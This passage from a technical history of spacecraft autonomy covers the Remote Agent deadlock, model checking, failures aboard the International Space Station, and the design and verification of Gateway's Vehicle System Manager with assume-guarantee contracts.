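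2. Before A goes to sleep, task B makes a change and sends its signal. Since no task is asleep yet, the signal wakes nobody.
3. Task A goes to sleep and waits for a signal that has already passed.
4. Task B finishes its work and waits for a signal from A.

The remedy is a "critical section", which the executive's programmers had left out. It makes the check and the start of the sleep a single step that no other task can interrupt.

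The developers reported that this order of events had never occurred in thousands of similar races between the tasks on the ground. That gives little reassurance. If the bad order has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in each race, the probability of running 5,000 races without seeing it is (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in C(20, 10) = 184,756 ways, and ordinary testing gives little control over which of these occur.

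A model checker, by contrast, explores every order of execution in a model of the program. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, 2000) describes how NASA researchers applied one to part of the executive in 1997 and found five errors in the way its tasks interacted. One was a missing critical section, which the developers corrected. The same kind of error later stopped the experiment, in a part of the code the researchers had not modeled.

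After the deadlock, some of the researchers tried to find its cause without being told what it was. One group read the code and picked out a suspicious part, and another modeled that part and ran a model checker on it. They found the deadlock over a weekend. This suggests that wider use of model checking before launch could have prevented the failure, although an error is easier to find when you know one exists.

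Deadlock is also relatively easy to specify. Engineers do not have to list the faults that could cause it, because they can use the general rule that whenever a task starts waiting, it must eventually stop waiting. The hard part is building a model that includes all the relevant code and is still small enough to check.

On 21 May the team ran a shorter scenario of about six hours, which covered the remaining aims of the experiment. The team had prepared a correction for the deadlock but did not send it, because it thought a repeat was unlikely. That was reasonable for a six-hour test with controllers standing by, but a rare timing error would be much more serious in software that keeps a crew alive for three years.

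### Why other missions were slow to adopt it

The Remote Agent's builders expected such autonomy to become common. In 2010, Frost, of NASA's Ames Research Center, wrote that autonomous systems had succeeded whenever missions used them, but that adoption had been "relatively slow." He does not mention the deadlock, so his account is probably a little too favorable. It is more useful on the reasons project managers gave for hesitating.

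Their most common question was whether the software would add to the risk of the mission. Frost restates this as a comparison between the failures that autonomy could fix and the new failures that its software could cause. In symbols, autonomy reduces the risk of losing the mission if

f × s > n

where f is the probability of a failure that would otherwise end the mission, s is the share of those failures that the software would fix, and n is the probability that the new software itself ends the mission. If f is 2 per cent and s is one half, n has to be below 1 per cent.

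For most probes, f is small because safe mode gives engineers on Earth time to deal with a fault. Autonomy then adds little benefit, and even a small n can outweigh it. With a crew far from Earth, f is larger because fewer faults can wait. But a software error could kill the crew, and it is difficult to establish by testing that n is small, for the reasons given earlier.

Cost was another obstacle. Managers could estimate the cost of writing and testing the code more easily than the savings in operations or the value of a rescued mission. Autonomy also required engineers to define the interactions between subsystems early, so projects had to spend money on software earlier. Frost adds that some managers expected too much of the software or feared losing control of it.

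Frost wanted NASA to reuse software between missions and to fly it repeatedly, at first as a secondary experiment. Deep Space 1 had flown under a programme for testing new technology, but by 2010 there was no long-term strategy for developing and testing spacecraft autonomy. This left a circular problem, because managers wanted software that had already flown, and new software could get a flight record only by flying. Frost also observed that human spaceflight had been "remarkably devoid of autonomy", and he named life support and power among the systems that could benefit from it.

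### What later missions have done

Some missions did adopt parts of the approach. A later version of Livingstone diagnosed faults on the Earth Observing 1 satellite. The satellite's software, which NASA used regularly from 2003, also chose some of its observations. In 2004 it detected unusual heat at Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, and scheduled another observation. In 2007 the two Orbital Express spacecraft demonstrated docking and propellant transfer without direct human control.

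By January 2024 the list was longer, but most of the additions were specialized. In *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators*, Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues (2024) distinguish autonomy within one subsystem from autonomy that coordinates several. Within one subsystem, software has guided probes to asteroids and landed rovers on Mars. Coordination has a shorter record, and the main examples are Earth Observing 1 and a small satellite called ASTERIA. Agia and colleagues knew of no spacecraft that had operated fully autonomously in deep space for extended parts of a mission involving complex interactions with its surroundings.

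Coordinating life support and power requires models of how each affects the other. Agia and colleagues point out that simple models may leave these effects out, while detailed ones may require measurements the spacecraft cannot make or more computing power than it has.

Battery charge is an example. At its simplest, software estimates the charge by adding up the power that comes in and subtracting the power that goes out:

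E(t + Δt) = E(t) + (P_in − P_out)Δt

The probe that Agia and colleagues simulate has two batteries of 40 watt-hours each. If the software underestimates consumption by 1 watt and nothing corrects it, the error equals the batteries' entire capacity after 80 hours. A better model could account for temperature and battery age, but someone would have to supply those relationships and the necessary sensors.

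The simulated probe flew toward a small body under normal conditions. Its software followed priorities set by hand: charge the battery, then correct the course, then send data to Earth. The study left heat to later work, although it noted that temperature could strongly affect other subsystems. On a crewed ship, cooling connects the power system with the carbon dioxide unit, so leaving cooling out would remove one of the main reasons for coordinating the two.

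### What fault protection cost

Most missions continued to rely on fault protection (which NASA also calls fault management), the traditional combination of monitors and prepared responses. This was expensive too. In April 2008, NASA brought about a hundred specialists together in New Orleans after fault protection had contributed to cost overruns and delays on several science missions.

The workshop found that unexpected cost and schedule growth tended to appear during final integration and testing. Projects had underestimated how complicated the testing would be and had assigned people and equipment to it too late. Responsibility was often spread over several groups, which left gaps and overlaps, and engineers at different organizations used different terms for the same things. These findings resemble Lutz's from fifteen years earlier. In both, no team had covered certain requirements,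 and the omissions became visible when the parts first ran together.

The growth comes late partly because engineers cannot finish a fault response until they know how the hardware behaves, and they cannot test it fully until the rest of the spacecraft is available. Responses can also interfere with each other. A vehicle with 50 responses would have 1,225 pairs, or 2,450 cases if either response can begin first. At four hours per test, one testbed would need 9,800 hours, or more than 13 months of running day and night. Engineers can rule out many pairs by analysis, but only if they know which responses share equipment.

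Software had meanwhile been growing quickly. The *NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity*, which Dvorak edited in 2009, compared the number of lines of code on different spacecraft.

| Spacecraft | Year in the study | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 1968 | 8,500 |
| Voyager | 1977 | 3,000 |
| Space Shuttle | 1980 | 470,000 |
| Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter | 2005 | 545,000 |

The code grew by a factor of about 180 in the 28 years from Voyager to the Mars orbiter, or roughly tenfold every 12 years. Lines of code are a crude measure, because some code is reused and some lines are much harder to get right than others. But the software also took over functions that hardware or people had performed, so part of the growth came from engineers having to specify more.

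The study argued that projects create some of this complexity themselves, through requirements that nobody has justified and hardware choices that leave problems for the software to solve. It recommended recording the reason for each requirement and putting more effort into the overall design at the start. The pumps in the Houston water plant that could not report their speed are a small example of such a hardware choice.

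NASA's draft *Fault Management Handbook* of 2012 turned similar advice into guidance for projects. It treats fault management as its own engineering discipline, which should begin with the first mission concept and develop alongside the normal functions. Starting early should expose missing requirements while the hardware is still affordable to change. It also means paying specialists before a project has built much hardware.

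NASA also requires crewed vehicles to handle failures in their own software. According to its 2023 guidance, backup computers usually run the same program as the main one, so the vehicle must detect critical software faults, warn the crew and let them override the automation. It must also tolerate at least one software error without using its emergency systems. Deep Space 1 had a simple form of this protection. Its ordinary flight software kept working when the Remote Agent stopped, but it was people on Earth who noticed that the engine was still running.

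## 2000 to 2015: what the International Space Station's failures showed

People have lived aboard the International Space Station since 2000, and ground controllers have done most of the diagnosis that NASA once planned to automate. The station's failures therefore show which situations engineers had listed in advance, how much the automatic responses handled, and what people had to work out themselves.

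### Separate controllers aboard and a large team on the ground

Jones writes that each process in the station's life support has its own conventional controller, much as in the 1966 test chamber, and that nothing more advanced coordinates them. NASA's *The International Space Station* (2018), a book by the station's flight directors, describes the people who do the coordinating. One flight controller in Houston, called ETHOS, continuously monitors the oxygen, carbon dioxide and water, and another, called SPARTAN, commands the power system. The Russian segment has its own life support equipment and a control center near Moscow. Centers in Japan and Germany look after those partners' laboratories. During serious anomalies, engineers in a Mission Evaluation Room also work on the problem alongside the flight controllers, according to Defense Media Network.

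The flight directors write that something usually fails during every shift. With three shifts a day, that would be more than 1,000 failures a year, though most are as minor as a frozen laptop.

The equipment aboard does respond to some events by itself, mostly those that can't wait for a person.

| Event | Automatic response | What people do next |
|---|---|---|
| Too much current flows to a device | The switch that feeds the device opens | Find the cause, then restore or replace the device |
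| Cabin pressure rises above 777 mmHg | A valve releases air into space | Replace the lost gas |
| A detector senses smoke | Software sounds the alarm, stops the fans and closes the vents between modules | Find the fire, cut its power and put it out |
| Readings suggest that ammonia is leaking into the cabin's cooling water | Software sounds the alarm, stops the fans and closes the vents | Take shelter, test the air and decide whether to leave |

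A simple rule can also cover many situations. In sunlight, a regulator keeps the line from each solar array at about 160 volts. Another unit charges the batteries while the line is above a set point of 151 volts and draws on them when the line drops below it. The voltage may drop because the station has entered the Earth's shadow, another part of the station is shading the array, or the array has failed. The unit responds the same way in each case, so the designers did not have to write a separate rule for each cause.

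This rule doesn't help when the batteries themselves run low. In normal use they discharge to 65 per cent of capacity in each pass through shadow, so the remaining charge could power the same load through fewer than two more passes. Before then, somebody has to decide what to switch off, and the choice depends on what the crew needs.

### The requirement that NASA deleted

NASA made one more attempt to put diagnosis aboard. According to Jones, Marshall Space Flight Center's detailed specification for the station's water recovery system, issued in December 2004, required FDIR. As mentioned earlier, engineers removed that requirement as too difficult in the January 2006 revision.

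Jones does not explain which part was difficult. It was probably isolation or recovery. Both need more sensors than detection does, as well as valves or spare units that software can command. Researchers had diagnosed faults in a simulated reverse osmosis unit by 2004, but the builders of a simulation can give it whatever sensors they choose.

The water equipment reached the station in November 2008. Jones reports that problems with life support in orbit then led NASA to put less effort into automating the whole system and more into making each machine reliable and easy to maintain. NASA's technology roadmap of 2010 left out life support automation and FDIR altogether. The 2015 edition also left them out of its life support section, but its robotics section named life support as a system that could become autonomous.

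### June 2007: one wire shuts down three computers

The Russian segment had two sets of three computers, so that the failure of one computer would not disable a set. On 13 June 2007, all six lost power while a space shuttle was docked. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007), which draws on internal NASA reports, the atmosphere control system then stopped, and the station could not fire its thrusters to stay steady.

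Two explanations for the computer failures were wrong. Russian officials first blamed poor-quality power from a newly installed solar array, and another theory was that the enlarged station was building up an electric charge as it moved through the Earth's magnetic field. Engineers also suspected that a power-monitoring device was producing false commands, so the crew used jumper cables to bypass it. *Tense Day Ends in Some Relief for Space Station* reports that four of the six computers were running again by that Friday.

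The crew found the cause only weeks later, when they took the equipment apart and saw wet, corroded pins in the connectors. The monitoring device protected the computers from power surges by switching them off. Its "off" command went to all three computers in a set, and when corrosion short-circuited the line that carried it, all three shut down. The water came from a malfunctioning dehumidifier nearby, part of the life support system that the computers controlled. Cold air from the dehumidifier had chilled the cables enough for moisture to condense on them.

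The designers had anticipated power surges and the failure of a single computer, but not a fault in the protective device. The automatic response made things worse, because the false "off" command stopped the computers. To see how much the shared line matters, suppose each computer has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. If the shared line has a one in 10,000 chance of shorting, the chance of losing all three rises to about one in 10,000, and making the computers more reliable would hardly change it.

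IEEE Spectrum concludes that the same failure on the way to Mars would probably have been fatal. That may be too pessimistic, since the crew restored the computers with jumper cables before any replacement parts arrived. But the crew had engineers on the ground to suggest the bypass and a shuttle docked to the station. The bypass also left the computers exposed to real surges. It would be hard to write a rule for when software may disable a safety device, because the software would have to determine whether the danger the device reports is real.

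### July 2010: a pump failure that NASA had rehearsed

On 31 July 2010, the station had a failure very similar to the one described in the first section of this reference, in which a short circuit trips the switch feeding a coolant pump. Van Cise, Kelly and colleagues report in *Experiences with Extra-Vehicular Activities in Response to Critical ISS Contingencies* that a pump on one of the two external cooling loops drew too much current and its switch opened. The station lost half the cooling for its American segment. The loops had no backup pumps and could not be connected to each other, so a failure of the second pump might have forced the crew to abandon the station.

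The pump's failure was one of the "Big 14", a set of failures outside the station that would need rapid repair and for which a NASA team had prepared spacewalks between 2006 and 2008. Flight controllers had also practiced for it in many simulations. The automatic response only opened the switch. The crew and the ground team then turned off equipment that would have overheated, in what IEEE Spectrum's *ISS Repair Space Walk* calls a "prescripted" power-down.

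They turned off experiments in the Japanese and European laboratories and most of the American science racks, according to Spaceflight Now. The astronauts installed jumpers to move some equipment to the working loop, and life support and critical communications kept running. Software could probably have carried out much of the shutdown, because people had already decided the order, but it could not have installed the jumpers.

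The repair was less predictable. On the first spacewalk, on 7 August, ammonia leaked from a connector the astronauts were trying to close. They spent the rest of the spacewalk on the leak and came in after eight hours without removing the pump. Engineers on the ground suspected that sideways force on the stiff, pressurized hoses was keeping the seals from closing. They lowered the pressure in the loop from about 390 pounds per square inch toward 130, which would make the hoses easier to handle while keeping the ammonia liquid. On 11 August the connector came off at the first attempt. The crew installed the new pump on 16 August, and the station was back to normal the next day, 17 days after the failure.

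Van Cise and colleagues credit the earlier preparation for the speed of the first spacewalk, which took place within a week of the failure instead of the planned two to four weeks. They also report that the team had received little or no money for engineering analysis, so it had concentrated on a repair without the station's robotic arm. One of the arm's two power supplies depended on the failed loop for cooling, and nobody knew how long that supply could run uncooled. After the pump failed, managers decided to use the arm, and engineers had to do the analysis in a hurry.

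The team had also not planned for a second failure. That is understandable, because 14 possible first failures, each followed by any of the same 14, make 196 sequences. NASA later set up a larger team to do more of this work in advance.

A case in 2013 shows why such sequences are hard to list. In July, water leaked into astronaut Luca Parmitano's helmet during a spacewalk and nearly drowned him. Engineers had still not found the source of the contamination that caused the leak when the cooling system had another major failure in December. According to NASA, the crew needed two spacewalks to replace a faulty ammonia pump, using spacesuits that might have had the same problem. Someone listing only the cooling system's faults would have missed this combination, because the spacesuits are needed for the repair but aren't part of that system.

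### 2010: an organic compound nobody was testing for

Also in 2010, an instrument aboard the station showed that total organic carbon in the recovered drinking water was rising. It measured the amount of carbon but could not identify the compound. Chemists on Earth tested water samples for the organic compounds on their routine list, but none explained the rise. They then searched for unknown substances and found dimethylsilanediol, a small molecule that contains silicon.

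The water processor's automatic controls did not respond, because they checked only the finished water's electrical conductivity, which an uncharged molecule like this one barely changes. Toxicologists judged that the compound was not dangerous at the levels in the water. The carbon level fell after the crew replaced the processor's filter beds, but engineers did not yet understand why, and the level rose again in 2012.

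Twenty years earlier, Dewberry had warned of this kind of failure, in which the filters cannot remove a contaminant and the monitors cannot identify it. Better diagnostic software might have used the carbon readings to flag the filters as possibly worn out, but it could not have identified the compound, because no instrument aboard could detect it. A limit on total carbon would not have been enough either, because total carbon does not distinguish a harmless compound from a poison. Deciding whether the crew could keep drinking the water required a laboratory and a toxicologist.

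### January 2015: a false ammonia alarm

The station's heat exchangers transfer heat from water loops inside the cabin to ammonia loops outside. If the barrier in a heat exchanger breaks, ammonia can enter the cabin and kill the crew within seconds. On 14 January 2015, an alarm indicated such a leak. NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers* describes the response. Software immediately stopped the fans and closed the vents between modules. The crew moved to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, closed the hatch and tested the air.

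Engineers had specified this situation more fully than any of the other three. The procedure in the flight directors' book depends on how much ammonia the crew measures in the Russian segment. Below 30 parts per million, they may take off their masks. Between 30 and 1,000, they wait a few hours for the gas to disperse. Above 1,000, they enter their Soyuz capsules and clean the air there with the filters in their respirators. If the air in a capsule contains about 1,200 parts per million or more, they don't have enough filters to clean it and must return to Earth quickly.

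The crew measured no ammonia, but they took the reading behind a closed hatch, so it could not show whether the American segment was safe. Flight controllers looked in other data for the signs a real leak should have produced and did not find them. They then started a pump in one of the internal cooling loops as a further check. The alarm had come from an unusual computer problem, and the crew went back in after nine hours.

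The automatic response was wrong about the leak, but it was still a good rule. If C is the cost of a false alarm, L the loss from ignoring a real leak, and p the probability that an alarm is real, the software should respond whenever

p × L > C

Here C was at most nine hours of work for six people, and L could have been their lives, so the response makes sense even if only a small fraction of alarms are real. The response is also easy to reverse. The decision to reopen the hatch is harder to delegate, because a mistake could kill the crew. Model-based software could make the same comparison the controllers made if its model included the possibility of a computer falsely reporting a leak.

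The procedure also requires a segment without ammonia and capsules that can reach Earth within hours. A ship on its way to Mars could be designed with a separate refuge, but its crew could not take the last step, a quick return to Earth.

### How often serious anomalies occurred

*Characterization of How CO2 Level May Impact Crew Performance* (Beard, 2020) cites a NASA analysis by Vera and colleagues of the station's early record. During the first two years of operations, an event that could have caused the loss of the crew or the mission occurred about once every two months on average, or about twelve times in total. Vera and colleagues estimated that a third of these events, about four, were time-critical.

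At the same rate, a three-year voyage to Mars would have about 18 serious events, six of them urgent. If urgent events occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of at least one is

1 − e^(−6) ≈ 99.8 per cent

This is probably too high, because the station was new and crews were still assembling it. But even at a tenth of that rate, the probability would be 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45 per cent.

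The figures are a weaker guide to how many situations software would have to handle without preparation. They depend on analysts' judgments of what could have happened and, as Beard reports them, don't separate failures crews had rehearsed from those nobody had foreseen. The definition of an anomaly she quotes includes both unexpected events and ordinary hardware damage. A pump failure with a prepared response and a short circuit in a protective device could both count as serious and urgent, but only the second would require a new diagnosis.

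### The case for simple controllers

In their 2003 paper, Boulanger and Jones argue that simple controls, with some scheduling, are adequate for life support. One of their reasons, which Jones gives, is that reliable control requires as few components as possible.

The argument depends on buffers, the stocks of air and water that keep a crew alive while a machine is out of service. The station's pressurized volume of about 916 cubic metres makes it a large buffer. If all carbon dioxide removal stopped with six people aboard, the gas's partial pressure would rise by about 2.7 mmHg a day, assuming well-mixed air. In the 100-cubic-metre cabin used in earlier examples, four people would produce the same rise in about four hours.

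The 100 litres of water in the earlier example last four people ten days. If the water processor breaks and the crew need one day to notice, two days to find the cause and one day to make the repair, they still have six days to spare. Software that found the cause in an hour would save them work, but it would not make them safer. A processor that broke half as often would need half as many repairs, so with a large tank it is better to spend the money on reliability.

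In 2019, Jones reached a similar conclusion about research. The station's equipment still failed often and was hard to maintain, and he thought recycling more of the air and water and making the machines reliable mattered much more than advanced control or AI. He also thought life support could adopt methods that other industries had developed, without paying for its own research.

The station's failures support part of this argument. Better hardware would have helped in 2007 and 2010: separate "off" lines for the computers, a backup pump for each cooling loop, and an instrument that could identify compounds in the water. More elaborate software could not have supplied any of these. Two of the four failures also began in the equipment meant to protect the station, since the monitoring device shut down healthy computers and a computer problem set off the ammonia alarm. Each extra layer of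 protection can add failures like these.

### How small buffers and distance weaken the case

Fast diagnosis becomes necessary, rather than just convenient, if the crew have 30 litres of water instead of 100. The water then lasts three days, but noticing, diagnosing and repairing the fault takes four. If software finds the cause in an hour, the total falls to just over two days and the crew finish the repair in time.

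Jones accepts this point. He writes that more complete recycling, closer connections between processes and smaller buffers would all require more capable control. His priorities are therefore in some tension, because he ranks more complete recycling above automation.

Because the station was close to Earth, its teams could get spare parts, return water samples to a laboratory and, if necessary, bring the crew home. Flight controllers could also start diagnosing a problem within minutes. According to NASA, a hole 0.6 cm wide would take about 14 hours to lower the station's pressure to the minimum that can support life. In a ship of 300 cubic metres, the same hole would take about four and a half hours. Five exchanges with Earth at the longest Mars delay would use up 3 hours and 40 minutes of that, so the crew or the software would have to diagnose the leak.

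Boulanger and Jones's argument is also stronger for control than for diagnosis. A simple controller can hold pressure or temperature steady as long as its equipment works, but it can't detect that corrosion has joined two wires or that a leak reading is false. On the station, people diagnose these faults, so its good safety record with simple controllers also reflects the abilities of its ground teams.

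Some designers have returned to the older plan for this reason. Jones describes a 2018 UTC Aerospace Systems study of life support for missions far from Earth. The study's controller has four levels, for the habitat, the life support system as a whole, each subsystem, and the sensors and actuators, much like the four tiers proposed for Space Station Freedom. The designers compared seven methods for finding faults and chose a Bayesian network, a diagram that links possible faults to their symptoms through probabilities. A touch screen would display the results to help the crew and ground teams locate the fault more quickly.

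## 2017 to 2026: the Gateway station's control software and its written contracts

Gateway was a small space station that NASA planned to put in lunar orbit. Its control software revived the layered plan for Space Station Freedom, with one program, the Vehicle System Manager (VSM), above the controllers of the separate modules. Engineers also wanted written contracts between those controllers, so that they could check each controller separately and still draw conclusions about the whole station. NASA stopped work on Gateway in 2026, before any of it had flown.

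### Why an empty station needed a manager

NASA designed Gateway for crews of up to four people to stay about 30 days. It expected the station to be empty for 11 months of each year, and for up to three years at a time, according to *A Distributed Hierarchical Framework for Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, by Badger, Strawser and Claunch.

Radio contact near the Moon is frequent and has little delay, so controllers on Earth could have handled many problems. *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration* (Anderson and Badger, 2024) gives three reasons for putting authority aboard the station anyway. Earth would be unable to intervene during long communication outages, NASA wanted to prepare for the delays of a Mars mission, and a large ground team is expensive.

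Safe mode, which can be enough for a robotic probe, was not enough for Gateway even when the station was empty. The air had to be fit to breathe before the next crew arrived, which meant restarting life support with nobody aboard to inspect it. The software could switch to a backup unit but could not replace a broken part, so Anderson and Badger considered maintenance robots essential too.

Space agencies in different countries were to supply the station's modules, only some of which would contain life support equipment. Units in different modules had to be able to back each other up, which a controller inside one module could not arrange.

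Badger, Claunch and Mathis explain in *Modular Autonomous Systems Technology Framework* that NASA had been reluctant to automate anything on a crewed spacecraft unless a fault required a faster response than the crew or ground controllers could give. More faults meet that condition far from Earth.

### The hierarchy and its four functions

The VSM was at the top of the hierarchy. Below it, each module had its own manager, which supervised subsystems such as power distribution and life support. Each controller handled the problems it could and reported the rest to the level above. The VSM would have full authority when the station was empty and out of contact, and people could reduce that authority at other times.

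The VSM had four functions. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Function | Main duties | Example before a crew arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Mission and timeline management | Creates and carries out schedules | Starts the air equipment two days before docking |
| Resource management | Allocates power and other limited supplies | Reserves power for the equipment's heaters |
| Fault management | Monitors the station and coordinates responses across modules | Starts a unit in another module if one fails |
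| Vehicle control and operation | Sets the station's configuration and mode | Changes from uncrewed to crewed mode |

Badger, Strawser and Claunch trace a fault through the lower levels. A switch trips and cuts power to some experiments and to an instrument that monitors the cabin air. The power controller detects the tripped switch. The life support controller detects that the instrument has stopped but cannot determine whether it has broken or lost power. Both report to the module's manager, which commands the life support controller to wait while the power controller tries to restore the circuit.

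If an experiment is drawing too much current, the switch trips again. The module's manager then turns the experiment off and orders another reset. If the problem is in power generation, which is in a different module, the manager passes the problem up to the VSM.

This arrangement reduces what each team has to describe. The life support team records that the instrument depends on something outside its own system, and the designers of the module's manager record what it depends on. But a fault caused by an unrecorded dependency will not reach the right manager. For example, on the International Space Station in 2007, moisture from a dehumidifier corroded the connectors of the station's control computers. A hierarchy like Gateway's could have diagnosed that fault only if someone had included the moisture in a model.

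Badger and her colleagues tested a similar fault in about 2017, using simulated life support and, in some runs, real power hardware. As a crew capsule approached the habitat, a power fault shut down part of life support, and the power controller could not reset the relay. The manager sent the capsule a request to wait at its next stopping point. It then found the overload, switched off a science experiment on the same relay and reset the relay. Once the air readings were acceptable, the manager let the capsule continue.

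A later test used a slower fault, in which coolant leaked into the cabin and raised the humidity. The software gradually warmed the cabin to compensate, and when the station passed into shadow, the heaters' extra demand could expose worn battery cells. The software tracked trends in the coolant level and the battery's power draw. Badger and colleagues report that their framework worked as expected in both this test and a version of the earlier one, though the engineers had chosen the faults, as in the Remote Agent experiment.

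### A contract between power and life support

An assume-guarantee contract is a written promise that a component will behave in a stated way as long as stated conditions hold around it. The following pair is an illustration, not part of Gateway's design.

| Subsystem | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The arrays supply at least 6 kW on average, the battery is at least 30 per cent charged, and total demand is at most 6 kW | Life support receives 1 kW, with interruptions of at most 30 minutes and at least six hours between them |
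| Life support | It receives that supply, and at most four people are aboard | The one-hour average of carbon dioxide stays at or below 3 mmHg |

In the 100-cubic-metre cabin used in earlier examples, carbon dioxide rises by about 0.35 mmHg in 30 minutes without removal, so air that starts at 2.3 mmHg stays within the limit. The contract's six-hour gap is necessary because a supply that was repeatedly off for 30 minutes and on for five would otherwise satisfy the guarantee.

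A component satisfies its contract if its guarantee holds whenever its assumptions do. Let A be the power system's three assumptions, S the promised supply, N the condition that at most four people are aboard, and G safe air. The two contracts are

A → S and (S ∧ N) → G

and together they give

(A ∧ N) → G

In words: if the arrays, battery and demand are within their limits and no more than four people are aboard, the air is safe.

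Each team can now check its own contract. If the power system and life support each have 1,000 possible states, checking them together could involve a million combinations. Checking them separately involves 2,000 states, plus a comparison of what one side guarantees with what the other assumes. That comparison is also useful when different organizations build the parts. If the life support team had assumed interruptions of at most ten minutes, the comparison would reveal the mismatch before anyone built the equipment.

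### What happens when an assumption fails

If one solar array jams and the arrays supply 4 kW instead of 6, the power system's first assumption is false, so its contract no longer guarantees anything. The battery still makes up the missing 2 kW. If it holds 20 kWh, it will fall from full to 30 per cent in seven hours.

The power controller reports that the assumption has failed and that the supply will last about seven hours. Since the arrays belong to another module, the report goes up to the VSM, which must choose 2 kW of equipment to switch off. Life support reports nothing yet because its own supply is normal. The station can continue under a second contract that assumes only 4 kW from the arrays if the VSM reduces demand in time and someone has already written that contract.

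If the VSM fails to do so, life support eventually loses its supply and can offer only a weaker guarantee than normal. Badger and colleagues' framework can check simple assumptions when data enters a part of the program, and simple guarantees just before data leaves it. A failed check can stop that part and alert the operators. It can also start another procedure that keeps only some guarantees, such as those that protect safety.

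For life support, this procedure might drop the 3 mmHg limit, run the fans from a reserve battery and sound an alarm. Designers have to write each fallback and still decide how bad the air may become. The power contract's three assumptions alone can fail in 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations, though many of these combinations could share a response.

At first, the framework enforced contracts only between parts of the same controller. *Formal Guarantees for Autonomous Operation of Human Spacecraft* (Badger, 2023) describes contracts between different controllers, as in this example.

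### How a missing assumption escapes the proof

A false assumption can trigger a check only if the contract states it. Suppose the station has two modules, only one of which removes carbon dioxide, and a fan moves air between them. The life support contract doesn't mention the fan. While the crew sleep in the other module, a loose bag drifts over the duct and blocks it.

Every check on the assumptions still passes because the power supply is normal, four people are aboard, and the sensor beside the removal unit shows clean air. If the second module is 50 cubic metres, carbon dioxide there will rise by about 7 mmHg in eight hours.

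The proof contains no logical error. The life support team checked its contract against a model in which air moved freely between the modules, and the proof for the whole station assumed that result. HAMR, a separate tool for component-based software, works the same way. It checks that each component's guarantee implies the assumption of the component it connects to, and its system-level proof treats the components' contracts as axioms. Neither step would detect that a contract omits something it should include, such as a fan.

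With a carbon dioxide sensor in the second module, the software could check the guarantee where the crew are and detect this problem, even if the designers had not listed everything that could block a duct. They would still have to put sensors in the right places and decide what the software should do when the cause is unknown.

### The 2023 prototype

In *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management*, Aaseng, Do and colleagues built a prototype VSM that combined a planner, a diagnosis engine and a program for carrying out plans, with a fourth component to coordinate them. The team had already combined planning, diagnosis and execution in a 2018 habitat demonstration. The new prototype had to replan an engine burn that would change Gateway's orbit. This task poses a problem similar to life support because one failure affects the timing of many other activities.

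The main engine needs four minutes for the burn, while the smaller backup engines need an hour. Two control paths lead to the main engine, each with a power switch and a controller card. An open switch is a temporary fault that the software can correct by resetting the switch, but a failed card is permanent. These four faults can occur in 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations. Only the four that include both failed cards permanently disable the main engine.

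The diagnosis engine uses a table that links faults to tests. When a test passes, the diagnosis engine rules out every fault the test covers, and the remaining faults are suspects. For example, if a pump is not turning but tests show power at the supply and after the switch, the pump itself must have failed. Another program then works out the consequences. If one card fails, the main engine is still usable but has no backup path, and if two cards fail, the station needs the other engines.

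The software first treats a fault as temporary. It runs the repair, waits, and checks whether the fault is still there. After three failed attempts, it treats the fault as permanent. It also waits for the reported consequences to settle, because a permanent fault in one path and a temporary one in the other can briefly look like a reason to replan.

For the planner, the schedule is a set of equations and inequalities, with times in minutes. When the main engine fails, the first equation below changes to the second:

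end of burn = ignition + 4

end of burn = ignition + 60

The burn must take place during a "thermal excursion", a departure from normal thermal conditions that can last at most two hours. A later experiment needs another excursion, and at least ten hours must separate the two:

start of second excursion ≥ end of first excursion + 600

The longer burn therefore delays the earliest start of the second excursion by 56 minutes. The users also have two preferences: that one experiment should come before another, and that it should run while a large antenna on Earth is available. The planner chooses the schedule with the highest value of

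V₁y₁ + V₂y₂

where each V is the importance of a preference, and each y is 1 if the schedule satisfies it and 0 if not. In the case that Aaseng and colleagues illustrate, the planner cannot satisfy both. It keeps the experiments in order, moves the first one outside the antenna's window and cancels the data transmission that depended on the antenna.

The new plan also depends on what the software has already done. The original schedule switches off the main engine's heaters 20 minutes before ignition. If the engine fails before then, the planner deletes that step, but if the heaters are already off, it has to keep the step and extend it.

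The prototype replanned successfully in all seven scenarios, but the team had simplified the problem. The tests always identified a single cause for each fault, the backup engines never failed, and people had written the original plan in advance. The rules for coordinating the components, such as the limit of three repair attempts, were also written into the program rather than into a model that engineers could check or change separately.

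If the tests could not distinguish some faults from others, engineers might need a response for each set of faults that might be responsible. Aaseng and colleagues call the number of such sets "formidable" (twenty faults can form 1,048,575) and suggest choosing the response by the function the station has lost, much as the earlier calculation reduced 180 faults to 15 lost functions. They add that collecting the knowledge this requires would still be difficult.

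### What model checking covered and what tests had to cover

Projects usually leave most verification until late in development, when errors cost more to correct. Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger's *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture* describes a plan to verify the VSM continuously, from the first requirements to the end of its service in orbit.

Engineers used model checking on parts of the design. They derived contracts from the VSM's most important uses and broke them down into contracts for smaller components. They wrote the contracts in temporal logic and modeled the relevant state machines, which describe a component's modes and how it changes between them. They then ran the model checker TLC on these models, according to *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023).

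The team checked safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. In some cases it also checked liveness properties, which state that something required will eventually happen. This method can find deadlocks like the one that stopped the Remote Agent in 1999. But the team checked only models of key state machines, so errors could remain in the flight code or in the rest of the station.

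The team relied on tests for these. Engineers would first test individual components on desktop computers, then move to an emulator called "Gateway in a Box", and finish on hardware equivalent to the flight computers. They planned to randomly vary conditions around standard scenarios, such as a change of orbit, the arrival of another spacecraft or a specified fault. Separate tests would cover extreme values.

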